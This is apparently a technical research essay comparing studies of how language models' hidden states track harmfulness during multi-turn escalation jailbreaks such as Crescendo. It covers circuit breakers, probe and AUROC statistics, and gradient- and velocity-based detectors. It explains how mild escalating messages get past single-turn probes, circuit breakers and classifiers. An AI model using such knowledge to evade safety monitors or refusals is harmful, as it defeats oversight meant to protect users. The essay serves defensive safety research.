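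These experiments mostly concern factuality, so they don't show that a harmfulness direction would reverse during an escalation attack. They do suggest inserting unrelated harmful and harmless requests late in the conversation to test whether the direction still separates them. But passing this test wouldn't prove that the direction still works for the subject of the attack, because in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments the classifier classified unrelated questions correctly while it reversed on the relevant ones.

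They also found similar changes whether the model had taken part in the conversation or received a script written elsewhere. This is reassuring for Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, because they carried out their five main attacks by hand on the circuit-breaker model, then ran the same conversations through the original Llama, which had not written the replies.

### Which statistic to report

The simplest statistic is the mean projection, the average distance of a group's hidden states along the chosen direction. It shows whether the group has moved, but it needs a comparison group to show whether the movement is specific to harmful conversations.

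Bullwinkel and colleagues report the share of answer tokens that a probe classifies as harmful. They trained the probe, a small neural network, on hidden states from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single-turn examples. They labeled every token in a harmful example "harmful", including words such as "the" and "of". A score of 40% therefore means that the probe classifies 40% of the tokens' hidden states as more like those from the harmful examples than those from the benign ones, not that 40% of the answer's content is dangerous. They acknowledge that the probe's boundary between the two classes may partly reflect some other difference between the training examples and Crescendo conversations.

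Husieva and Alvarez report AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so it can improve even when the share classified as harmful falls sharply.

For example, suppose that the projections of benign and harmful conversations each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At turn 1, the benign mean is 0 and the harmful mean is 1. By turn 5, the benign mean has fallen to −3 and the harmful mean to −1. A probe trained on single messages classifies any projection above 0.5 as harmful at every turn.

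With equal spreads, the AUROC depends only on the distance between the means:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The AUROC rises because the distance between the means grows from 1 to 2. The share of harmful cases above the threshold is $1 - \Phi(0.5 - \mu_{\text{harm}})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. This share falls because the harmful group's mean, $\mu_{\text{harm}}$, falls.

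| Invented example | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign mean | 0 | −3 |
| Harmful mean | 1 | −1 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Harmful cases above 0.5 | 69% | 7% |

At turn 5, harmful conversations are easier to separate from benign ones, yet the probe classifies nearly all the harmful ones as benign. Husieva and Alvarez would therefore find that the harmfulness signal in this model's hidden states had become clearer, while Bullwinkel and colleagues, using their fixed probe, would find that it had mostly disappeared.

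The model's representations would still contain the information needed to catch the attack. Moving the threshold to −2 at turn 5 would catch 84% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 16% of benign ones, compared with 69% and 31% for the best threshold at turn 1. But if the model's own refusal mechanism works like a fixed threshold and doesn't adjust in a similar way, the attack could succeed even though the model represents the difference between harmful and benign cases more clearly than before.

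AUROC also depends on the benign cases chosen for comparison. Husieva and Alvarez build their harmfulness directions from harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, but test them on 50 harmful and 50 benign goals that are not matched by topic. Many of the benign goals are everyday questions, such as how to cook a turkey. As a conversation gets longer, more of its subject matter enters the context, so AUROC could rise partly because the topics become easier to tell apart. Long, harmless conversations about the same sensitive subjects would be a harder test.

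### Activation velocity

The statistics above describe where a hidden state is. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, measure how far it has moved since the previous turn. They built a detector for conversations that try to extract private information from AI assistants, such as medical details that an insurance agent should not receive. Their target is therefore privacy-violating intent, which differs from general harmfulness. By default they read the last token of the prompt, and define activation velocity as

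$$v_t^{\ell} = a^{\ell}_{t} - a^{\ell}_{t-1}$$

where $a^{\ell}_{t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ after the conversation up to turn $t$. Their full formula also divides by a time step, but this is always 1, so velocity is simply the difference between two successive hidden states.

Das and Fioretto train a linear probe on these differences to find a direction $w_{\text{vel}}$ that distinguishes the movements of malicious conversations from those of benign ones. They then add up the movement along it:

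$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \left\langle v_k^{\ell}, w_{\text{vel}}^{\ell} \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product. The detector flags a conversation when this total, called the cumulative drift, passes a threshold. In one multi-turn test, it caught every attack.

Although $C_t$ is a sum over turns, it keeps no record of the route. Each hidden state except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to

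$$C_t = \left\langle a^{\ell}_{t} - a^{\ell}_{0}, w_{\text{vel}}^{\ell} \right\rangle$$

with $a^{\ell}_{0}$ as the starting state. Suppose again that hidden states have two numbers, that the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and that a conversation moves from (2, 1) to (6, 3) and then back to (4, 2). The two movements contribute 4 and −2, for a total of 2. Going straight from (2, 1) to (4, 2) also gives 2. A conversation that came close to a harmful request and retreated can therefore get the same score as one that moved there steadily.

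If every conversation starts from the same state, cumulative drift is the projection of the latest hidden state minus a constant. The method then differs from an ordinary projection in how it chooses the direction, because it trains the probe on changes between turns instead of on the hidden states themselves. The separate velocities would be more useful than their sum for studying when a refusal signal weakens.

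### When cosine similarity misses the signal

The statistic may also miss a difference that is present in the hidden states. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with personas in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*. They had three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters play 30 characters in 15-turn conversations, and recorded the hidden state just before each reply. They then tried to identify the character using several methods, including a linear probe and a method that used the labels of the ten most similar hidden states by cosine similarity.

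The table gives the average AUROC for telling each character from the others. The last two rows also use cosine similarity, but after reducing each hidden state to ten dimensions. One row uses dimensions that help identify the characters. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the dimensions along which the hidden states vary most, whatever causes that variation.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
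|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, all dimensions | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cosine similarity, ten dimensions chosen with labels | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity, ten dimensions chosen by PCA | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On Qwen3 and Mistral, cosine similarity identified the characters only a little better than guessing, even though a linear probe identified them fairly well from the same hidden states. Using the labels to choose dimensions recovered much of the lost information, while PCA made the results slightly worse. The signal lay along a few directions that contribute little to the overall similarity between two hidden states. The gap between the probe and cosine similarity did not grow systematically over the conversation, so Sun and colleagues found no sign that longer dialogues cause it.

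They studied personas, and harmfulness may make up more of the hidden state than a character's personality does. The problem also doesn't apply to every use of cosine. For example, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score is a difference between two cosines, which amounts to projecting the hidden state, scaled to length 1, onto a direction built from labeled examples.

The finding matters more for plots of hidden states. Bullwinkel and colleagues use PCA to plot the hidden states of Crescendo answers alongside those of harmful and benign ones. For the original Llama, the two axes account for only 6.7% of the variation. They call these plots a rough visualization and train their probes on all 4,096 dimensions. If Crescendo answers overlap with benign ones in such a plot, the model may still represent them differently along directions the plot omits.

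## Whether the final harmful answer sits in a benign region

The idea that an escalation attack keeps a model in a benign region rests mainly on one small study, which Bullwinkel and colleagues presented as a workshop poster at ICML in July 2025. They wanted to explain why Crescendo gets past circuit breakers, a defense that stops most single-message jailbreaks.

### Circuit breakers

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but the model can still write harmful text if an attack gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) aimed to disrupt the hidden states that produce harmful text. They argued that these states do not depend on which attack is used, so the defense would not have to anticipate new attacks.

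Zou and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on two sets of examples. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, all written by an uncensored language model. The retain set contains ordinary instructional conversations and the innocent questions from XSTest. For Llama-3, they also added refusals to the retain set so that the copy would still be able to refuse.

On the circuit-breaker set, the training compares the hidden state of the original model, $h_{\text{orig}}$, with that of the copy, $h_{\text{cb}}$, for the same text. It then reduces this loss:

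$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{break}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{cb}})\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the original hidden state is (3, 4). The copy starts with the same state, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If the training moves the copy's state to (4, −3), the dot product is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, and so is the loss. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), would not lower the loss any further, because ReLU turns the cosine of −1 into 0. The training therefore pushes the copy's hidden states for harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original ones.

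On the retain set, a second loss keeps the copy close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{cb}} \rVert_2$$

The training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. For Llama-3, the weight on the first loss falls from 10 to 5 over 150 steps, while the weight on the second rises from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues applied the first loss at layers 10 and 20.

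The resulting model tends to produce nonsense when it starts to write a harmful answer. Single-turn attacks on it succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time.

### Five attacks, each with a fixed final answer

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five Crescendo conversations in depth, using the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its circuit-breaker version. The goals concerned an incendiary weapon, self-harm, an illegal drug, phishing and a firearm modification. When the researchers sent these goals directly to the circuit-breaker model, it refused four normally and produced nonsense in response to the self-harm request.

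They carried out the five attacks by hand because the verdicts of the language models they used as judges did not always match their definition of success. They wrote the success criteria themselves, without basing them on official policy or expert advice.

They took their 2,400 harmful reference examples from the circuit-breaker set and their 2,400 benign ones from the retain set. They used the last layer of the original model, because harmful and benign examples generally separate better in later layers, and layer 20 of the circuit-breaker model, because the fine-tuning had targeted that layer.

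They then compared the hidden states of each attack's final answer after the full Crescendo conversation with those after the direct request alone.

### The same words in different contexts

Bullwinkel and colleagues first plotted the hidden states on the two axes along which the reference examples vary most. For the original Llama, even the harmful and benign reference examples barely separated. After the full conversation, the final answer was slightly closer to the benign examples, while after the direct request it was generally close to the harmful ones.

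The results were much clearer for the circuit-breaker model, where the reference examples formed separate harmful and benign clusters. The answers mostly overlapped with the benign cluster when they followed the full conversation, but shifted toward the harmful cluster when they followed the direct request instead.

Since only the context differed, this result is a problem for the argument behind circuit breakers. If a harmful answer's hidden states depend on the preceding conversation, a defense trained on one kind of conversation may not work in another.

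Bullwinkel and colleagues used their probes to measure the effect in all 4,096 dimensions. The probes had test accuracies of 0.997 for the original Llama and 0.999 for the circuit-breaker model. They consistently classified many more of the answer's tokens as harmful when the answer followed the direct request than when it followed the full conversation.

The researchers then restored the conversation one turn at a time, starting from the last. In both models, the share of tokens classified as harmful tended to fall as they restored more turns. They plotted these shares without listing the values, but described the drop from one turn to two as usually sharp. With the whole conversation restored, the answers were closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones.

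The one-turn reading helps rule out the possibility that the probes simply failed to classify these subjects as harmful. In the two weapon conversations, for example, the last message is a short follow-up that names nothing harmful. If the probe still classifies much of an answer as harmful after such a message, it must be responding mainly to the words of the answer. In most of the attacks, adding one earlier turn was enough to make the probe classify many of the same words as benign.

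Only the firearm attack showed no sharp drop from one turn to two. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that its subject may be unlike the harmful examples in the circuit-breaker set. This is plausible, since Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers worked best on categories of harm close to their training data. But an unfamiliar subject can't be the whole explanation if the direct request raised the firearm answer's score too, as the word "consistently" in the paper implies. There were only five attacks, so one exception matters a good deal.

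### What the probes detect

The test accuracies probably overstate how well the probes recognize harm in new text. Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their data to training and 20% to testing. Their appendix defines each example as the hidden state of one token and does not mention keeping all of an answer's tokens in the same set. If the random split was by token, an answer of 100 tokens would contribute about 80 to training and 20 to testing, so the probes would be tested on answers they had partly seen in training.

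In an earlier experiment, Zou and colleagues trained a probe of the same size on the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same two sets of examples, and stopped the model whenever the probe flagged a token. The average success rate across plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack fell from 32.6% to 6.8%. The model wrote those answers during the test, so this kind of probe can recognize harm in new single-turn answers.

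That experiment also shows why an answer with a low share of harmful tokens could still be detected. Zou and colleagues' monitor stopped the model after a single flagged token. It used a threshold chosen to limit false alarms, so the two results can't be compared directly, but a few high-scoring tokens in a Crescendo answer could be enough to trigger it.

For the circuit-breaker model, the label "harmful" has a narrower meaning. Fine-tuning had pushed the hidden states of the circuit-breaker set away from their original form, and the probe uses examples from that set at one of the affected layers. The probe may therefore detect mainly whether the circuit breaker has activated. Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose attacks that had succeeded against this model, and those attacks could hardly have succeeded if the circuit breaker had turned the answers into nonsense. This choice nearly guarantees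 a benign reading after the full conversation. The same answer shifts toward the harmful cluster when it follows a direct request, which is more informative.

A more direct test would compare the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models, without a probe. Zou and colleagues gave both models the fixed opening of a harmful answer and measured the cosine between their hidden states. From layer 10 onward, the cosine changed dramatically before either model had written anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their five conversations through both models, so they could have made the same comparison for each turn they restored. A cosine that stayed high throughout the answer would show that the circuit breaker had not activated.

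The original Llama has no circuit breaker, so its results are better evidence about whether an ordinary model represents the answer as harmful. But its probe may also have learned something other than harm. An uncensored model wrote all the harmful reference answers, while most of the benign ones come from ordinary assistant conversations, so the two sets probably differ in style as well as harmfulness.

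A difference in how likely Llama is to write the answer could explain why the same answer gets a different label in each context, though a difference in writing style can't. The last layer feeds directly into Llama's prediction of the next word, so its hidden states may reflect whether the text is something Llama would write. Llama would normally refuse to produce the harmful answer after a direct request, but the answer is a likely continuation at the end of a Crescendo conversation. The harmful reference answers are also unlikely text for Llama, so a probe trained on them could partly detect how unexpected an answer is. It would then give the results that Bullwinkel and colleagues found even if Llama represented the answer as equally harmful in both contexts.

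The "benign" label is ambiguous too. If the 2,400 benign examples include some of the refusals in the retain set, the probe was trained to classify tokens as benign even when they followed a plainly harmful request. A benign reading would then mean only that the text does not resemble a harmful answer, and would be weak evidence of whether the model had recognized the request as harmful.

### Whether any long conversation would have the same effect

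The probes were trained on single-turn examples, so they may simply work badly on long conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that both probes and language models have trouble with long contexts and multi-turn data.

The sharp drop between one turn and two fits this explanation, because the probe was trained only on single-turn inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost the same shares when they joined each conversation into a single user message, which suggests that the turn markers are not responsible. But the joined message is as long as the original conversation, so this test doesn't rule out an effect of length.

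A better control would put the same harmful answer after Husieva and Alvarez's neutral history, in which harmless turns precede the direct request. If the share of harmful tokens fell as far as it does in a Crescendo conversation, escalation would not be needed to explain the drop. If the share stayed high, the length of the conversation alone could not be the cause. A second control would use harmless conversations about the same subjects to test whether benign answers also shift as the history grows.

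Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that, whatever the probes detect, the difference shows a gap between single-turn defenses and multi-turn attacks. This more modest conclusion is sound, because a safety probe that fails on long conversations is a weak defense regardless of why it fails.

The result may not generalize, because it comes from only five conversations. Having hundreds of tokens doesn't make up for this, since the tokens of one answer share the same context. All five attacks also succeeded, so the result doesn't show whether failed Crescendo attempts produce equally benign readings. If they do, those readings can't explain why some attacks work and others don't.

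### Answers that become more harmful as the model writes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, also recorded hidden states during the answer, but found movement in the opposite direction. They built a defense that monitors a model as it writes, and defined its benign and harmful regions using the tokens of harmless and malicious instructions. They left out harmful answers because these are often missing or cut short when models refuse malicious requests.

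They reduced the hidden states to fewer dimensions and gave each answer token a risk score:

$$\hat{P}_t = d_{\mathcal{B}}(h_t) - d_{\mathcal{M}}(h_t)$$

Here $d_{\mathcal{B}}$ and $d_{\mathcal{M}}$ are the distances from token $t$'s hidden state, $h_t$, to the centers of the benign and malicious instruction groups. Each distance accounts for the group's spread, so the same gap counts for less in a direction where the group varies widely. A positive score means the token is closer to the malicious group.

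At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden state was often in the benign region. As the model wrote its answer, the average score moved toward the harmful region in all three models that Liu and colleagues plotted. Vicuna-7B's score moved almost immediately, while Llama-2-7B's took more than 37 tokens. Chua and colleagues similarly found that the harmfulness signal in single-message attacks recovered once the answer was under way.

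These results don't directly contradict the Crescendo study. Liu and colleagues tested their defense on 12 attacks, including ActorAttack but not Crescendo, and most of the 12 were single-message. Their plots also average over many jailbreak attempts, so they do not show what happens in an escalation attack on its own. The two studies also use different reference examples, so an answer could be close to malicious instructions by one measure and still be unlike the harmful answers that Bullwinkel and colleagues used.

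Liu and colleagues follow the answer from its first token onward, while Bullwinkel and colleagues combine all its tokens into one percentage, which discards their order. An answer that began in the benign region and crossed into the harmful one near the end could still have a low percentage. Plotting the probe's score for each token of the five Crescendo answers, in order, would show whether this happened.

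### The missing measurement of the request

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that Crescendo works because mild messages keep the model in a benign region turn after turn. This claim is about how the model represents a series of requests, but all their measurements come from the final answer.

| Question | Evidence from the five attacks |
|---|---|
| Does the final answer look benign to a single-turn probe after the full conversation? | Mostly yes, in both models |
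| Does the final request look benign before the model answers? | None, because the study did not measure request tokens |
| Did the earlier turns look benign as they happened? | None, because the study measured only the final answer |
| Does a benign reading cause the model to comply? | None, because the study did not change the reading to test its effect |

The hidden states of a finished answer are a poor substitute for those of the request. When a model begins to comply or refuse, it has only the hidden states from the conversation so far, while those of the finished answer also contain information about the words the model has written since. A model could represent a request as harmful, comply anyway, and produce an answer that a single-turn probe classifies as benign.

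Husieva and Alvarez criticize Bullwinkel and colleagues' study for relying on five hand-made attacks, one attack method and one model, and for measuring only the answer. They measure requests instead, so their study does not replicate the original experiment. If they are right that harmful requests become easier to distinguish as an attack proceeds, Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation of why the model complies is weaker, but the original measurements of the final answer could still be correct.

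## How the harmfulness signal changes as the attack proceeds

Husieva and Alvarez took request-side measurements, which the Crescendo study lacks. They ran three families of attack against three models and measured how well the hidden states separated harmful conversations from benign ones at early, middle and late turns.

### The conversations

GPT-4o acted as the attacker and made 20 attempts at each JailbreakBench goal with each attack family. Each attempt lasted at most ten turns. The 100 harmful goals alone account for 2,000 attempts per family on each model, or 18,000 across all families and models.

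Husieva and Alvarez took the 50 harmful and 50 benign test goals from WildJailbreak. To keep these different from the goals used to build the directions, they compared each candidate in meaning with JailbreakBench goals in the same category and dropped the most similar half. A direction that captures only the subjects in JailbreakBench should therefore do badly on the test goals. The harmful goals vary a lot in severity, and a few are requests for pictures or videos, which none of these models can produce.

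Husieva and Alvarez report 95% confidence intervals for their AUROCs but don't say whether they resampled goals or individual conversations. Twenty attempts at one goal share a subject, so treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

### Separability rises over the conversation

Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful and benign conversations were hard to tell apart at early turns and much easier at middle and late ones, though they give the values only in charts. The improvement was largest for Crescendo and ActorAttack, and the middle to late layers separated the two kinds of conversation best.

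The rise was also clearest along the final-turn direction, which had the highest AUROC overall and changed little from layer to layer. The single-prompt and depth-matched directions varied more and did worse in early layers.

A rise along the single-prompt direction would be more informative than one along the final-turn direction, which comes from late turns, and they may have found one. When comparing the harmfulness direction with the outcome direction, they report that AUROC generally increased from early to late turns. They use the single-prompt direction's symbol for the harmfulness direction there, but describe it only as the difference between harmful and benign cases at the end of the attacker's message, which fits three of their four directions.

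According to the methods section and the chart captions, the harmfulness readings come from the last token of the message, but the abstract contradicts this.

### Why a rise is expected

An attack is labeled "harmful" because of the attacker's goal, even if its first message is an ordinary history question. At the first turn, AUROC measures how well the hidden states distinguish the mild opening of an attack from that of a benign dialogue, and there may be little difference to detect. By the last turn, the attacker is asking for the harmful content or something close to it.

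Any attack that moves from mild to explicit requests should therefore produce a rising AUROC if the model represents the requests with some accuracy. Husieva and Alvarez suggest this explanation themselves. The result is still evidence against one version of the benign-region idea, in which hidden states at the end of each request look the same as those for harmless requests until the attack is over.

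The test goals are not matched by topic, so topic differences could also produce some of the separation. One way to check is to train a second classifier on the text alone. Tsatsos (2026) did this for single prompts in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which trained probes on four base models (models before chat training) to detect the harmful prompts in XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used only short sequences of characters.

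On a second test set, OR-Bench, the same probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64, so for one model the probe was only 0.03 better. Much of what looks like a harmfulness signal can therefore come from wording, and how much depends on the test set.

The same problem can arise in conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a user's request still lacks information the model needs. Probes trained on dialogue turns reached AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935, but a classifier that used only word counts could also recover the signal. Husieva and Alvarez report no text-only comparison, so it is unclear how much of their AUROC comes from topic and wording.

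### Whether the attack hides harm

AUROC doesn't measure how high either group's reading is, so it can't establish Husieva and Alvarez's conclusion that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

Suppose that the average harmfulness reading is 1 for benign requests, 6 for a harmful goal stated directly and 3 for the last message of an attack on that goal, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. The AUROC for separating attacks from benign requests would be 0.98, close to perfect, even though the attack would have removed 60% of the difference between the direct request and a benign one. If the model refuses only when the reading is above 4, the attack succeeds by hiding harm, but a researcher could still use the reading to detect almost every attack.

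Husieva and Alvarez sent the same goals directly as a baseline, so they could have compared the average projection of the last message with that of the direct request. They report only AUROCs and cosines, so this comparison is missing.

Their harmful group also seems to include failed attacks, since they define it by the attacker's goal and don't mention excluding failures. A failed attack may end with a blunt request that the model represents as plainly harmful and refuses. If such cases produce much of the separation between groups, the harmfulness reading could be high in failed attacks but low in successful ones. Testing their conclusion requires the AUROC for successful attacks alone.

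They also suggest that a model may represent a conversation as harmful well before the attack succeeds, because the harmfulness readings often stabilized earlier than the outcome readings. This is plausible for the middle turns, where separation was already substantial. But they describe their analysis as correlational, and they did not test whether changing the harmfulness signal would make the model refuse. A strong signal at turn 4 might therefore have no effect on that turn's reply.

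### Harmfulness and outcome point in different directions

The cosine similarity between the harmfulness and outcome directions was relatively weak in all three attack families, which is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the rise in AUROC. If the harmfulness signal alone determined whether the model refused, failed attacks would have higher harmfulness readings than successful ones. The outcome direction is calculated by subtracting failures from successes, so it would then point away from harm, and the cosine would be strongly negative. A weak cosine suggests that other factors decide most outcomes.

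The evidence is limited because the harmfulness and outcome directions come from different tokens, and Reblitz-Richardson's work suggests that such directions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine would be more useful if both directions came from the same token.

Husieva and Alvarez also found that, in most settings, the harmfulness direction separated its two groups better than the outcome direction separated its own. They infer that the refusal-related signal is less consistent. But telling a harmful request from a question about Napoleon is easier than telling a successful attack from a failed one when both have harmful goals.

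### Each attack family has its own direction

The final-turn directions from the three families had low to moderate cosine similarity. The Crescendo and ActorAttack directions were the most similar, while X-Teaming's was closer to perpendicular to both. A direction generally worked best on the family it came from and transferred moderately well to the others, with the weakest results for X-Teaming. That may be because X-Teaming gives each plan its own persona and setting, so its final messages have less in common with those of the other attacks.

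Husieva and Alvarez describe the attacks as taking different routes through hidden-state space, but the directions compare only final turns, so they show only how the endpoints differ. Two attacks could reach different endpoints by similar steps, or the same endpoint by different steps.

A low cosine can also coexist with useful transfer. Tsatsos works out how much separation a direction should keep when it is at an angle $\theta$ to the best one. If the harmful and benign hidden states form two equally wide, round clouds, the distance between their centers shrinks to a share $\cos\theta$ of its original size. Combined with the formula for AUROC, this gives

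$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{transfer}} = \Phi\!\left(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}})\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}}$ is the AUROC of the family's own direction, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. If a family's own direction reaches 0.95, another direction with a cosine of 0.4 to it should reach 0.74, and one with a cosine of 0.2 should reach 0.63. We'd therefore expect low to moderate cosines and moderate transfer if the three families share part of a harmfulness signal.

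Real hidden states don't follow this formula closely. Tsatsos applied his base-model probes to distilled versions of the same models, which their developer had trained on a stronger model's reasoning text. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by about 31° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than about 0.01. He also found that cosines between unscaled hidden-state directions varied with the prompts he used, from 0.63 to 0.99 in one model, because a few very large entries dominated the result. Husieva and Alvarez mention no rescaling, so their transfer results are probably more reliable than their cosines.

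### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the final answer in a Crescendo attack looks mostly benign, while Husieva and Alvarez found that the requests become easier to identify as harmful. The two studies have almost no measurement in common:

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Text measured | The final answer | The attacker's messages |
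| Attacks | Five successful Crescendo conversations, made by hand | Thousands of automated attempts with three attack families |
| Models | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its circuit-breaker version | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B |
| Reference examples | Single-turn requests with answers | Single requests, requests after filler turns, and last turns of conversations |
| Statistic | Share of tokens on the harmful side of a fixed boundary | AUROC |

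The two studies' results could differ because they analyzed different text, in which case both could be right. A model may represent the last request as more harmful than the first, but then represent its own answer as an ordinary continuation of the conversation.

The statistic could also explain it, since AUROC can rise even while a fixed boundary misses more of the harmful cases.

The reference examples probably matter as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes only on single-turn examples. Husieva and Alvarez got their best results from a direction built on late turns, and they conclude that harmfulness in a conversation is often poorly aligned with directions learned from single prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found much the same, but the studies interpret low readings from single-turn measures differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues take them as a sign that the model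 represents the content as benign, while Husieva and Alvarez take them as a sign that the representation of harm has changed.

The selection of attacks could also explain some of the difference, since all five Crescendo conversations succeeded. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to Llama-3-8B and Husieva and Alvarez found the same general trend in all three of their models.

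To settle this, a study would need to set a boundary using direct requests, then apply it to both the last message and the model's answer in the same successful attacks. Benign conversations of the same length and on the same subjects would show whether the scores also shift without an attack.

### A single-prompt detector applied to conversations

If harm looks different in a conversation, detectors developed on single prompts should struggle there. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this with GradSafe, which uses gradients instead of hidden states. GradSafe adds a compliant reply such as "Sure" to a prompt and computes the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would make that reply more or less likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in certain parameters. The score is the cosine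 between the new gradient and an average from known unsafe prompts:

$$S(x) = \cos\!\left(\nabla_{\theta_S}\, \mathcal{L}(x \oplus t,\, t),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $t$ is the compliant reply, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unlikely that reply is under the model, $\theta_S$ is the chosen set of parameters, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average unsafe gradient.

Sheta and colleagues applied this score to the user's messages and left out the model's replies. They scored each message alone or with a few of the messages before it, and took the highest score in the conversation. In another version, they joined all the user's messages and scored them once. The benign comparison was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. The table gives the AUROCs:

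| Attacks and model | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 537 human-written attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 149 successful Crescendo attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 537 human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On Llama, adding earlier messages made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since mild messages pull the gradient away from the unsafe average. Qwen doesn't fit this explanation, because detection there worked best with all the messages included, though no version did much better than guessing.

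The Crescendo result is more surprising, because an AUROC of 0.31 means that an ordinary conversation scored higher than a successful attack in about 69% of pairings. Length could explain part of this. The median successful attack had three user messages, while most of the WildChat conversations had more, and taking the highest message score favors longer conversations. But scoring all the messages at once, without taking a maximum, still gave an AUROC of 0.32.

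A better explanation is that the attacker's messages look mild. Sheta and colleagues describe them as neutral and formal, while some WildChat conversations are emotional, touch on sensitive subjects or contain jailbreak attempts. Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier, also ranked the Crescendo messages as safer than ordinary chat, with an AUROC of 0.15 in the three-message version.

This supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that individual Crescendo messages contain little explicit harm, but doesn't show that the target model represents them as benign, because the detector never received the replies that the later messages refer to. Husieva and Alvarez gave their models the whole conversation and generally found weaker separation without the history, so the two results are compatible.

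In Sheta and colleagues' study, AUROC also depended on which attacks were included. Another 51 Crescendo runs had failed for technical reasons, leaving only the original harmful goal as a single direct request. Including them raised the one-message AUROC from 0.50 to 0.59. Direct requests from failed attacks could have a similar effect in Husieva and Alvarez's harmful group.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* tests probes on hidden states more directly, though outside safety. In three of the four models, single-turn probes for missing information reached AUROCs of only 0.20 to 0.55 on dialogue turns at middle and late layers. The direction that worked in dialogue was 57° to 81° away from all the single-turn directions taken together. By the formula above, a rotation of that size would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to between 0.79 and 0.59. A value below 0.5 requires an angle of more than 90°, so some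 of the single-turn directions must have partly reversed. No study has shown such a reversal for harmfulness.

### Thresholds move more than directions

A detector also needs a threshold, and thresholds seem to transfer less well than directions. Tsatsos set a threshold on XSTest at which his base-model probes caught 90% of the unsafe prompts. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores.

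These were all single prompts, so a threshold can fail even without a move from single prompts to conversations. This makes it less certain that the model's representations changed when Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe classified a falling share of tokens as harmful. The probe's boundary may instead be in the wrong place for Crescendo answers.

A threshold can also cause a detector to flag too many benign conversations as unsafe. Sheta and colleagues set theirs using 183 benign conversations written by a language model, mostly two turns long and about topics like cooking and travel. In the three-message version, the detector flagged 9% of these conversations but 91% of the benign WildChat conversations. The AUROC for human-written attacks changed less, falling from 0.98 to 0.76.

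Das and Fioretto found a milder version of the problem with activation velocity, the change in hidden state from one turn to the next. They trained their probe on conversations in which an attacker tries to extract private medical information from an assistant handling an insurance claim. They held back half of the 80 conversations, each 20 turns long, for testing, and the probe detected every test attack within three turns.

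They then tested the probe on live Crescendo attacks that sought the same information. With a threshold chosen on the original attacks, it took up to seven turns to catch every attack on one of the models. With the threshold set to zero, it caught them all within five turns, but it flagged one benign conversation for longer. So the direction still worked on a different style of attack, but the threshold needed to change.

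All these attacks had the same target, however, and probes transferred much less well to a different subject. A general harmfulness probe trained on WildJailbreak never exceeded 65% accuracy on single prompts seeking private insurance information. Even the privacy directions for two tasks, one involving insurance and the other scheduling a meeting, were nearly perpendicular. Das and Fioretto state that single-turn probes do not carry over directly to conversations, but they give no figures for a direct test.

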